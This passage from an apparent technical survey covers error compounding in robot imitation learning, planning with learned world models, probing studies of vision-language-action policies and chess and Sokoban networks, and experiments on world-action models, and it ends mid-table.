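Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations its demonstrations covered. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, a task of T steps would contain Tε mistakes on average. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100 that is 0.1, or one mistake in every ten runs.

But a mistake changes what the robot sees next. If its hand drifts towards the glass, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contains, and the error rate ε says nothing about how the policy behaves there. In the worst case every later action is wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for this case that grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation:

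1. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1), because the policy must get the t − 1 earlier steps right.
2. The policy is then lost, which costs it that step and all the remaining ones, T − t + 1 in total.
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives the expected cost. When Tε is small, this is about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly T²ε/2.

The theorem's upper bound on this sum is T²ε, which is 10 for the numbers above. The exact sum is 4.9, because the policy has a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake and loses about 51 steps on average when it does. Both are far above 0.1.

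| Steps T (ε = 0.001) | Mistakes don't compound | Lost after the first mistake | Bound: T²ε, at most T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

### Corrections from the expert

The obvious remedy is to train the policy on what to do after a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then controls the robot, and an expert labels each situation the robot reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

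With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. A hand that has drifted a little takes perhaps three steps to bring back, so u = 3 and the bound for 100 steps is 0.3. A tipped glass can't be put right, so u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. The linear guarantee therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable, and it is weakest for the accidents that matter most for safety.

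The ε in this formula is also harder to keep small, because it covers the situations the policy reaches as well as those the expert reaches. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training.

Labelling every situation takes a lot of an expert's time. Gao and colleagues describe variants that need less of it. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help only when several copies of the policy disagree or when its estimated chance of finishing the task is low. In HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes over when the policy performs poorly.

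Newer theory gives a better guarantee for plain imitation than the 2010 bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses policies trained to minimise −log π(a | o, instruction), the loss described earlier for VLAs. This loss depends on how probable the policy makes each whole demonstration, so the analysis can bound the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in an episode, instead of adding up errors step by step. For a deterministic expert and one network used at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to keep total error below a given level grows linearly with T, not quadratically. Without further assumptions, querying the expert can't improve on this.

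Their result assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the expert's actions are free of noise. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that with noisy expert feedback, offline imitation again depends exponentially on the length of the task, while interactive training depends on it only polynomially.

### Continuous movements and action chunks

A robot arm is always slightly off, so counting right and wrong actions suits it less well than it suits a board game. For an arm, it matters whether a deviation grows or shrinks. A 1 mm error that shrinks by 5% a step falls to about 0.006 mm after 100 steps, while one that grows by 5% a step reaches about 13 cm.

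*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert. Any smooth, deterministic imitator therefore makes large errors in one of them.

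The proof assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knew them could avoid the problem, though the computation might be impractical. This is a reason to learn a world model, but the robot may not need to consult it at run time, because the knowledge could be used during training.

Executing actions in chunks can also limit error growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed that if disturbances die out without feedback, long enough chunks keep the total error within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is. The deviation has time to shrink before the policy reacts to it. Disturbances often die out this way in robot arms because a fast low-level controller tracks the commanded hand position.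 If the system is unstable, no method that learns from clean demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth. Developers then have to disturb the robot while the expert controls it, so that some demonstrations contain recoveries.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, argue instead that chunking helps because the policy acts on older observations, which date from before much error had accumulated and so look more like the demonstrations. In their worst case, a policy that outputs one action at a time multiplies its error by about 2^T over T steps, and chunks of k actions reduce the factor to (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps and chunks of ten, the factor is 121 instead of about a million. A delayed policy, which chooses every action separately but from the observation k steps earlier, gets the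 same bound, so the improvement doesn't come from making fewer decisions.

Experiments by Lazzati and colleagues only partly support this. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, the success rate was 68.9% for single actions, 89.2% for chunks and 94.0% for delayed actions. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, the rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%. Choosing the delay at random at every step raised the delayed-action rate on that task to 71.8%, which they attribute to combining several predictors, as an ensemble does.

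All of these bounds rely on an assumption about how fast deviations grow. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured this growth in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by disturbing one action and tracking the resulting deviation. In demonstrations of lifting a cube, the deviation clearly grew over 24 steps for 21% of the starting states. It clearly shrank for none, and for the rest it changed too little or too inconsistently to classify. Over the first 8 steps, it grew for 70% of the states, so most of the growth happens early and the deviation then levels off.

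When the policy observed and replanned after every step, the deviation often stopped clearly growing but rarely shrank. This weakens the argument that reactive policies correct themselves through feedback. A policy has to learn to correct its errors, and ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of such corrections.

### Copying the wrong cue

An imitating policy can also fail because it has learned to base an action on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict the driver's braking accurately from the light. When that policy drives, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has started. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on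 the sight of the pedestrian instead.

More information can therefore make a policy worse, and the usual test on held-out demonstrations won't reveal it. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained two policies to drive in a video game, one with the car's past positions as input and one without. The policy with past positions predicted the held-out actions better, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and collided more often (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread in both). De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Pong when they added a symbol for the previous action to the screen.

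The previous action is a common false cue because most movements continue from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Nearby objects can also be false cues. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot arm's policy learns to find a cup by looking at the bowl beside it, so it fails when somebody moves the bowl.

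More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the light comes on every time the driver brakes. The data has to contain cases where only the cue or only the cause is present. De Haan and colleagues train a network that can act on any subset of the possible cues. They find the right subset by asking an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by running the network with different subsets and comparing the rewards. Their method needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger.

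Researchers still disagree about what causes these errors. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that blamed the mismatch between training and deployment situations rather than causal confusion. The paper treats the problem as unsolved under either explanation, and its examples include robot policies whose actions depend on the camera's viewpoint and not on the instruction.

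A consequence check could catch the braking mistake, because a model that predicts a collision unless the car brakes doesn't need the dashboard light. But a world model can also learn false associations, as in the earlier case where the wide reach looked risky because people used it when the glass was full.

### How prediction errors accumulate

A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each predicted state back into its world model to get the next one, so any error in the first prediction becomes part of the input to the second. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error in the predicted position of the robot's hand by a factor L and adds a new error of 1 mm. After k steps the error can reach 1 + L + L² + … + L^(k − 1) millimetres.

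| Steps predicted | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 4.9 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |

An L below 1 might describe a hand moving through free space under a good position controller, and an L above 1 a peg catching on the edge of a hole. The table optimistically keeps the new error at 1 mm per step. In practice, predicted states drift away from the training data, and the model becomes less accurate as they do. An imitating policy has the same problem, but here the drift happens in the computer's predictions before the robot moves, and the next real observation removes the accumulated error.

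*Search or Scoring?* (2026) points out that an error shared by all the candidates doesn't affect the planner's choice, since the planner only compares them. If the model places every reach 5 mm too far to the left, the ranking may well stay the same. The harmful errors are those that differ between candidates.

### Why search picks out the errors

Suppose a planner scores ten equally good candidate actions, and its scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The scores are unbiased, but the planner executes the candidate with the highest score, which is the one it overestimates most. This overestimate grows as the planner compares more candidates. On average, it is about 1.5σ for the best of 10, 2.5σ for the best of 100 and 3.2σ for the best of 1,000.

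Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *SAFER* (2026), which describes a planner for self-driving cars, states as a proposition that even a model unbiased for every candidate overestimates the one it selects.

If the candidates are equally good, the mistake only makes the planner overconfident. It becomes harmful when the model is less accurate about some actions than others. In a made-up example, a robot considers 90 familiar reaches, each with a true value of 0.7 and a prediction error of σ = 0.05, and 10 unfamiliar ones, each with a true value of 0.2 and a prediction error of σ = 0.5. On average, the highest predicted value is about 0.82 among the familiar reaches and about 0.97 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner therefore picks an unfamiliar reach about two-thirds of the time, even though all of them are much worse.

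Search algorithms add to the problem because they repeatedly generate new candidates near the previous winners, and so move towards wherever the model is too optimistic. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares the resulting plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a network. On released world models, between 7% and 52% of searches ended in such a plan, and clipping the actions lowered the range to 1% to 37%. The paper also cites an earlier case in which the true return fell as the search went on while the predicted return stayed high.

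*CriticJEPA* (2026) tests the same kind of model on different sets of candidates in a simulated maze. The model had to pick the best of eight, which guessing would do 12.5% of the time. It succeeded 27.0% of the time when the candidates came from a network that proposes actions for a given goal, but only 12.0% of the time when they came from a search. Presumably the search had already used the model's accurate predictions to rule out worse candidates, so the remaining ones differed mainly in the model's errors about them.

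Search is still useful because a score can be good enough to find an action that works, even if it doesn't reliably find the best one. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examined cases where the last round of a search contained at least one successful candidate. On one task, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 62% of these cases, compared with 38% for a random candidate. On two other tasks, the rates were 68% compared with 7%, and 83% compared with 11%.

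A planner's bad choice may also come from its scoring rule. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates the two causes by replacing the predicted outcomes with the real ones. If the planner then chooses well, the prediction caused the bad choice, but if it still chooses badly, a better world model won't help.

### What the remedies for planning cost

Frequent replanning, as in model-predictive control, is the standard protection against accumulated error, because each new prediction starts from a real state. The planner in *SAFER* replans ten times a second. Frequent replanning requires a fast model, and it doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because each new search still favours whatever the model overrates. It also comes too late if the first action tips the glass.

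Planning over a shorter horizon limits the error. In the table above, cutting a prediction from 20 steps to 5 reduces the worst error from 187 mm to 7.4 mm. But the plan no longer accounts for later consequences, such as a mug falling off the edge of a table after the hand lets go. A learned value function added at the end of the prediction can estimate the value of later steps, but the search can exploit errors in that estimate.

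Engineers can also penalise uncertainty by training several world models and lowering a candidate's score when the models disagree about it. If the penalty in the invented case equals σ, the score of the best familiar reach drops to 0.77 and that of the best unfamiliar one to 0.47, so the planner chooses correctly. But the penalty makes the planner cautious, so it will also reject an unfamiliar action that really is better. The penalty also fails when all the models make the same mistake, as they may if they learned from the same data.

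A planner can also stay close to demonstrated actions, where its model is most accurate. *SAFER* includes proposals from an imitation policy among its candidates, and the goal-based proposals in *CriticJEPA* have a similar effect. This loses some of the benefit of planning, because the planner can't choose the wide reach if the policy never proposes it. The planner also inherits the policy's false cues, at least until the world model rejects the actions they lead to.

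The remaining option is to improve the model where the search goes wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) runs the planner, records the actual results of its action sequences, and retrains the world model on them. This applies DAgger's idea to predictions. No expert has to label anything, because the correct outcomes come from the environment. But the method requires executing bad plans, which is easy in a simulator and may be expensive or dangerous on a real robot.

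### What worst cases leave open

We can't use these bounds to rank the two designs, because the imitation bounds depend on the rate of wrong actions, the planning results depend on the size of prediction errors, and no formula converts one into the other. Both also describe the worst problem that satisfies their assumptions, which may be very different from a real task in a kitchen. When Foster and colleagues trained imitation policies on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the policies did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

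Compounding error may not be the main reason that imitation fails. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared it with another cause, which is that people act on remembered information that a short-memory policy lacks. On a simulated furniture task, they trained policies on a scripted demonstrator that used only what the policy could observe. With 200 or more demonstrations, these policies did best when they reacted at every step. Executing actions in chunks helped only with 100 demonstrations, which suggests that compounding error matters most when data is scarce. When the demonstrator had a hidden memory, three rounds of DAgger-style corrections did not noticeably change the best chunk length, but giving the policy a longer memory did. With 1,000 demonstrations, a long-memory policy that replanned within a few steps succeeded 93.2% of the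 time, against 90.6% for the best short-memory policy.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that chunks help on the tool-hanging task even when the demonstrator has no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect the cause was a small dataset, or a demonstrator that failed about 30% of the time, since discarding its failures would make the remaining demonstrations look as if they depended on memory. If they are right, a robot with plenty of data and a long enough memory loses much less to compounding errors than the T² bound allows. For a fair comparison, a planner would need the same data.

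## Studies of what trained policies represent inside

Nobody has shown that the theorem about general agents applies to a robot policy. Researchers can instead record the policy's activations, the numbers its layers compute between observation and action, and test whether these contain information about what will happen. The policies in these studies learned only to output actions, so any such information would be a by-product of that training.

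### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to estimate some quantity from the activations of a larger network, which stays unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · x + b from a list of activations x. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on some recordings and test them on others. For the mug robot, they might record the activations just before each reach and train a probe to predict how far the glass will have tilted two seconds later. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

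A successful probe establishes only a correlation. The camera image shows how close the glass stands to the mug, so almost any network that processes the image will contain something that correlates with spills, and the probe itself may learn to predict spills from it. Researchers control for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network and comparing the scores. Even if the probe scores higher on the policy's activations, the policy may not use the information when it selects an action.

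Researchers can test whether a policy uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. They change the activations while the network runs, for example by adding the pattern that the probe associates with a tipping glass. If the robot then reaches around the glass, the policy uses this information. They repeat the test with a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter behaviour.

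### Future states in OpenVLA

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, probed a VLA with 7 billion parameters that learned by imitation. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 from each of its four parts. From the activations at each moment, the probes had to predict how the network's encoding of the camera image would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Predicting the later image itself would have been too easy, because neighbouring images are almost identical. The best probes reached these R² values on test data:

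| Part of LIBERO | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

An R² of 0.09 means that the probe's typical error is only about 4% smaller than if it had always guessed the average. At 30 steps, the error is between 30% and 42% smaller. The distant future is easier to predict because the arm barely moves over one step, and most of the change in the encoding is noise.

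Molinari and colleagues also ran permutation tests, which compare each probe with probes trained on randomly shuffled answers. They tested the 123 of 128 combinations of layer, probe type, horizon and task set that had a positive R², and all 123 passed. Passing rules out luck, but a probe would also pass if it had learned only that the arm usually goes down early in an episode and up later.

The comparison with raw embeddings, the image encodings that enter the network, is more informative. Probes with access to the activations beat probes on the embeddings alone at every horizon and in every part of LIBERO, but in 12 of the 16 cases in the table, the best probe received both. The activations also reflect the instruction and the movement the network is about to output, and both help to predict where the arm will be. A stricter baseline would include the instruction and that movement along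 with the embeddings.

### Predictions that hold only for the policy's own actions

The probes in this study predict what happens when OpenVLA carries on as usual. In the notation used earlier, with o′ for the later observation, that is

p(o′ | o) = Σ π(a | o) · p(o′ | o, a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. A consequence check needs p(o′ | o, a) separately for each candidate action, including those the policy would not choose.

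Suppose the mug robot always takes the wide reach. A perfect probe would then predict a 2% chance of a spill, however often the straight reach would cause one, because recordings of a policy, like demonstrations, contain no information about untried actions. If the robot sometimes took the wide reach and sometimes the straight one, its activations might indicate which was coming, and the probe could learn both spill rates.

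Molinari and colleagues suggest using such a probe as a safeguard, but they did not build the safeguard. The probe would translate an intended action into a readable prediction, and an operator or program could then veto the action. In principle, this could catch a bad action before the policy takes it, if the training recordings contained similar failures, but it could not show whether an alternative would be better.

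A direct test would keep the scene fixed, vary the action, and compare the predictions with what happens. Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, propose something close to this. They plan to train a world model that takes the action and the output of a VLA's vision encoder as inputs, but have not yet reported results. They write that success would suggest that VLAs carry an implicit model of the world's dynamics. This seems too strong, because the new world model would have learned the dynamics from its own training. Success would show that the encoder preserves enough detail for prediction.

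### Recognising success without foreseeing it

Another kind of probe estimates whether an attempt will succeed. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear probes on 1,400 successful and failed LIBERO attempts. The target was 0 throughout a failed attempt and rose towards 1 as a successful one neared its end. On tasks that the probe had not seen, the scores were:

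| Source of the activations | R² |
|---|---|
| π0.5 (a VLA) | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (an image network) | 0.51 |
| CLIP (an image and text network) | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.39 |
| Robot's joint readings | 0.11 |
| π0 (a VLA) | 0.07 |

DINOv2 and CLIP have never controlled a robot, so most of this signal comes from what the image shows. A stricter test compared moments from the same task and time step, so the probe could not rely on either. Across ten runs, the π0.5 probes scored the more promising moment higher 92% of the time. However, the probes could still use the visible state of the scene. At step 80, a plate that has almost reached its target looks more promising than one that has fallen over, and telling them apart does not require predicting what an action would do.

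Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose actions. π0.5 generated 16 short movements, a simulator ran each one, and the probe scored the resulting scenes. In a plate-pushing task, this raised success to 44.3%, compared with 26.7% for the policy's usual output and 33.7% for a random choice among the 16 movements. Success also rose in a wine-rack task, but hardly at all in a drawer-opening task. They conclude that the policy does not fully use what it encodes. The experiment supports this only in part, because the simulator predicted the outcomes and the policy's activations only helped to judge them. The simulator's own reward and success signals also influenced the choice.

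### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the activations of each of five VLAs during one task and inserted them while the policy was doing another. With π0.5, the arm followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time and succeeded at the current task in only 2.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. The arm followed the recorded path less often with GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) and SmolVLA (52.1%).

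The researchers repeated the test on a real robot arm and moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the recording. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on empty air. Without them, it went to the object's new position.

Grant and colleagues interpret the activations as a motor program tied to fixed coordinates, rather than a concept of the task that could adapt to a new scene. That describes the layers they changed, but those were the last two of 18 in π0.5's action network. By those layers, the network has nearly finished computing the movement, so replacing their activations at every step leaves little that could respond to the scene. Predictions of consequences, if the policy makes any, would have to influence the movement in earlier layers.

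### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have found stronger evidence in networks that play games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally searches through possible continuations, but the researchers switched the search off, so the network turned each position into a move in a single pass.

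The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker one did not. A probe identified the move Leela would play after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. The researchers then altered a detail of the board and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network's processing of the original board. When that square was the later move's destination, the network's confidence in the correct first move dropped by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37%. The network therefore uses information about its later move to choose the current one.

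Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines of play and looks up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position.

The network can also look ahead correctly and then choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The look-ahead was working as usual, but the late layers favoured safer-looking moves, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers weakened this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

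Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network had chosen. Trying both moves and comparing the estimates would therefore have corrected nearly all of these choices, without any new knowledge. This is the clearest case so far of a consequence check helping a network that already looks ahead.

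### Planning in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without an explicit world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

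One set of probes predicted, for each square of the maze, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second set predicted the agent's own route. Each probe used only the 32 activations per layer for its square, yet did far better than a probe on the raw board. When drawn together on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a longer one. By default the agent took the short route. They used the probes' weights to alter the activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned, and counted how often the agent solved the level the long way. The ranges cover the network's three layers:

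| Intervention | Using the probes' weights | Using random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the longer route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box along the longer route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less systematic. In selected examples, it first planned to push a box through a corridor, which would have failed because the agent couldn't get behind the box, and then switched to a longer route. The plan also changed when the researchers added a wall across a planned route.

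Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism for this in a similar network. Some of its connection weights encode how each possible push would change a box's position. Obstacles produce negative values that erase a blocked route backwards from its end, so that another route can replace it. The weights also cover pushes that the agent does not make, and the OpenVLA study could not test for that knowledge.

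If this account is right, the Sokoban agent does something close to checking consequences inside its own network, and it isn't a reactive policy in the sense used here. Its developers never programmed a check or gave it a separate world model. The label "model-free" describes how an agent learned, so we can't tell from it whether the trained agent evaluates consequences.

### Memory and time to compute

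The Sokoban agent has two advantages over a typical VLA. Its network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one moment to the next, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. Its convolutional layers pass information mainly between neighbouring squares, so the agent has to build a long route piece by piece. Bush and colleagues made the agent stay still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds, and the plans they read from its activations became more accurate with each round. During training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage when these plans appeared.

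Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network can represent its actions about 50 steps in advance. It sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, a behavior that training encouraged and that gives it more time to compute.

Most VLAs keep no memory between queries, so they would have to restart any half-finished plan with each new observation. Their fixed number of layers also limits how many steps of a plan they can work out in one pass. Even so, Leela looks ahead in one pass through 15 layers, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence. However, the Sokoban agent trained for 250 million steps and encountered the results of its own bad pushes, and Leela's network learned to match the choices of a search that had tried out many moves. Training a VLA only to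 imitate demonstrations puts much less pressure on it to compare consequences.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals, whose behaviour alone often doesn't show whether they act for the sake of an outcome. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable by letting the rat eat its fill or, as *Navigation through the complex world* describes, by pairing the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn from experience that pressing is now worth less.

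A rat should stop pressing if it presses for the food, but continue if it presses out of habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less after moderate training but often keep pressing after extensive training. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports the same persistence in extensively trained animals.

A planner with an explicit score passes this test if its world model predicts the outcome. With a spill penalty of 0, the mug planner takes the straight reach, which scores 0.9, over the wide reach, which scores 0.8. If the penalty is raised to 5, it takes the wide reach on its next attempt without retraining.

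*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to devalue an outcome for a machine: set its reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. An imitation-trained VLA has no reward to set, so the experimenter has to tell it. For the mug robot, a fair test would need several precautions:

- The policy must be able to make both reaches, and must normally choose the straight one.
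- The new instruction must concern the outcome, for example that water would ruin the papers on the table. "Reach around the glass" would test only whether the policy follows directions.
- No demonstration may have paired that instruction with the wide reach, because the policy could then have stored the response.
- Only the first reach counts, before the robot has seen a spill.
- An equally unfamiliar sentence about something irrelevant should leave the reach unchanged.

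Even then, a switch to the wide reach wouldn't prove that the policy predicted a spill. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* points out that a simple task can have many solutions, so experimenters should combine the test with interventions on the activations.

Nobody seems to have published a full devaluation test of a VLA. The nearest result comes from Grant and colleagues, who told π0.5 not to do a task. It did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also found that VLAs tend to carry out a familiar training task when the instruction asks for something else. They do not ignore language altogether, since removing the instruction cut π0.5's success from 92.6% to 5.8% in the part of LIBERO where one scene serves several tasks.

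This looks like the overtrained rat's behavior, with the scene as the cue, but a prohibition rules out an action rather than devaluing its outcome. π0.5 may also have ignored the prohibition because its training included few or no robot instructions containing "do not". A probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but the types differ in wording, so this does not show that the policy understood the prohibition. A convincing devaluation test would first have to show that the policy acts on such sentences in other situations.

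## Experiments on training policies to predict the future

Unlike the VLAs in the last section, world-action models (WAMs) are explicitly trained to predict the future. In 2026 several teams measured the effect of this by training otherwise similar policies with and without prediction. Prediction usually raised success rates, sometimes by one or two percentage points and in one test by 64. The teams disagree about whether a robot needs to keep predicting after training.

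### How a WAM learns

WAMs learn from the same kind of demonstrations as VLAs. A VLA trains on the current image and the actions that followed it, while a WAM also trains on the images that followed. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) started with a 5-billion-parameter video generator that had already learned from web video how scenes tend to move. It added an action expert, a 1-billion-parameter network that outputs chunks of 32 actions.

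Both networks learn to remove noise. Let y be the correct output, which is either the action chunk or a compressed version of the future images, and let ε be random noise of the same size. The training program picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and computes the mixture

y_t = (1 − t)y + tε.

The network receives this mixture, the observation and the instruction, and is trained to output ε − y. The loss is the squared error for the actions plus a weight λ times the squared error for the video.

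Suppose the correct output is a single command of 2 cm and the noise is −1. The network should then output −3 at every noise level. At run time the correct command is unknown, so the robot starts from pure noise at t = 1 and removes it in ten steps. Each step subtracts a tenth of the network's output, which here adds 0.3, so the value goes from −1 to 2. Future images go through the same ten steps, but they take up most of the computing time because they contain far more numbers than an action chunk and need a larger network.

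WAMs that imagine the future before they act split the choice of an action into two factors:

p(action | observation, instruction) = Σ p(future | observation, instruction) · p(action | observation, future),

where the sum runs over the possible futures. The first factor is the video generator and the second is the inverse dynamics model. The robot generates one future instead of computing the sum. Other WAMs remove the noise from images and actions together, so that each influences the other.

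Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, list four distributions that a WAM may learn: the two factors above, the direct policy, and the forward model p(future | observation, action). The forward model is the kind of world model that a consequence check needs, but the formula above doesn't contain it.

The first factor can be trained on video that has no recorded actions, which is plentiful. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on about 14,600 hours of footage of robots and people before training it on any actions. This training and a switch to generating video one chunk at a time together raised the success rate on a set of long simulated tasks from 68.4% to 97.8%.

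### Three benchmarks

Most comparisons use three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO has 40 tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, in four sets of ten that focus on spatial relations, object types, goals and long sequences. Each task comes with about 50 demonstrations. Many current policies succeed in over 95% of attempts, so LIBERO is no longer a good way to compare them.

LIBERO-Plus uses the same tasks but, after training, varies the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the object layout. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for two arms. Its clean scenes contain little besides the objects needed for the task, and its randomised scenes add clutter and vary the lighting, textures and table height.

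RoboTwin scores depend heavily on the training data. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on 50 clean demonstrations per task. Their policy without prediction succeeded 52.3% of the time in clean scenes and 12.7% in randomised ones. Yuan and colleagues added 25,000 demonstrations from randomised scenes to their training data, and Fast-WAM scored about 92% in both kinds of scene. The difference between the two policies' scores is therefore weak evidence about their designs.

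### Four ways to add prediction to one policy

Ma and colleagues started with a VLA made from a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and an action expert. They added prediction in four ways, keeping the demonstrations and the training schedule the same. In each design, the added task was to predict features of the camera images 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead. The features came from a separate image network, so the policy did not have to generate images.

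- **Training only:** the vision-language model's image features have to predict the future features during training, and the developers remove the predictor afterwards.
- **Extra tokens:** 16 additional tokens in the vision-language model collect information about the future, and the action expert reads them.
- **Parallel network:** a second network predicts the future alongside the policy, and the action expert reads its intermediate layers.
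- **Separate predictor:** a separate network completes its prediction, and the action expert reads the result.

The table gives success rates in percent. The RoboTwin column covers clean scenes and tasks whose demonstrations last more than 300 steps.

| Design | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, long tasks | Moving objects | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 96.7 | 71.8 | 30.7 | 10.6 | 45.0 |
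| Training only | 98.6 | 74.1 | 48.8 | 11.9 | 58.8 |
| Extra tokens | 97.6 | 72.9 | 57.0 | 13.5 | 56.3 |
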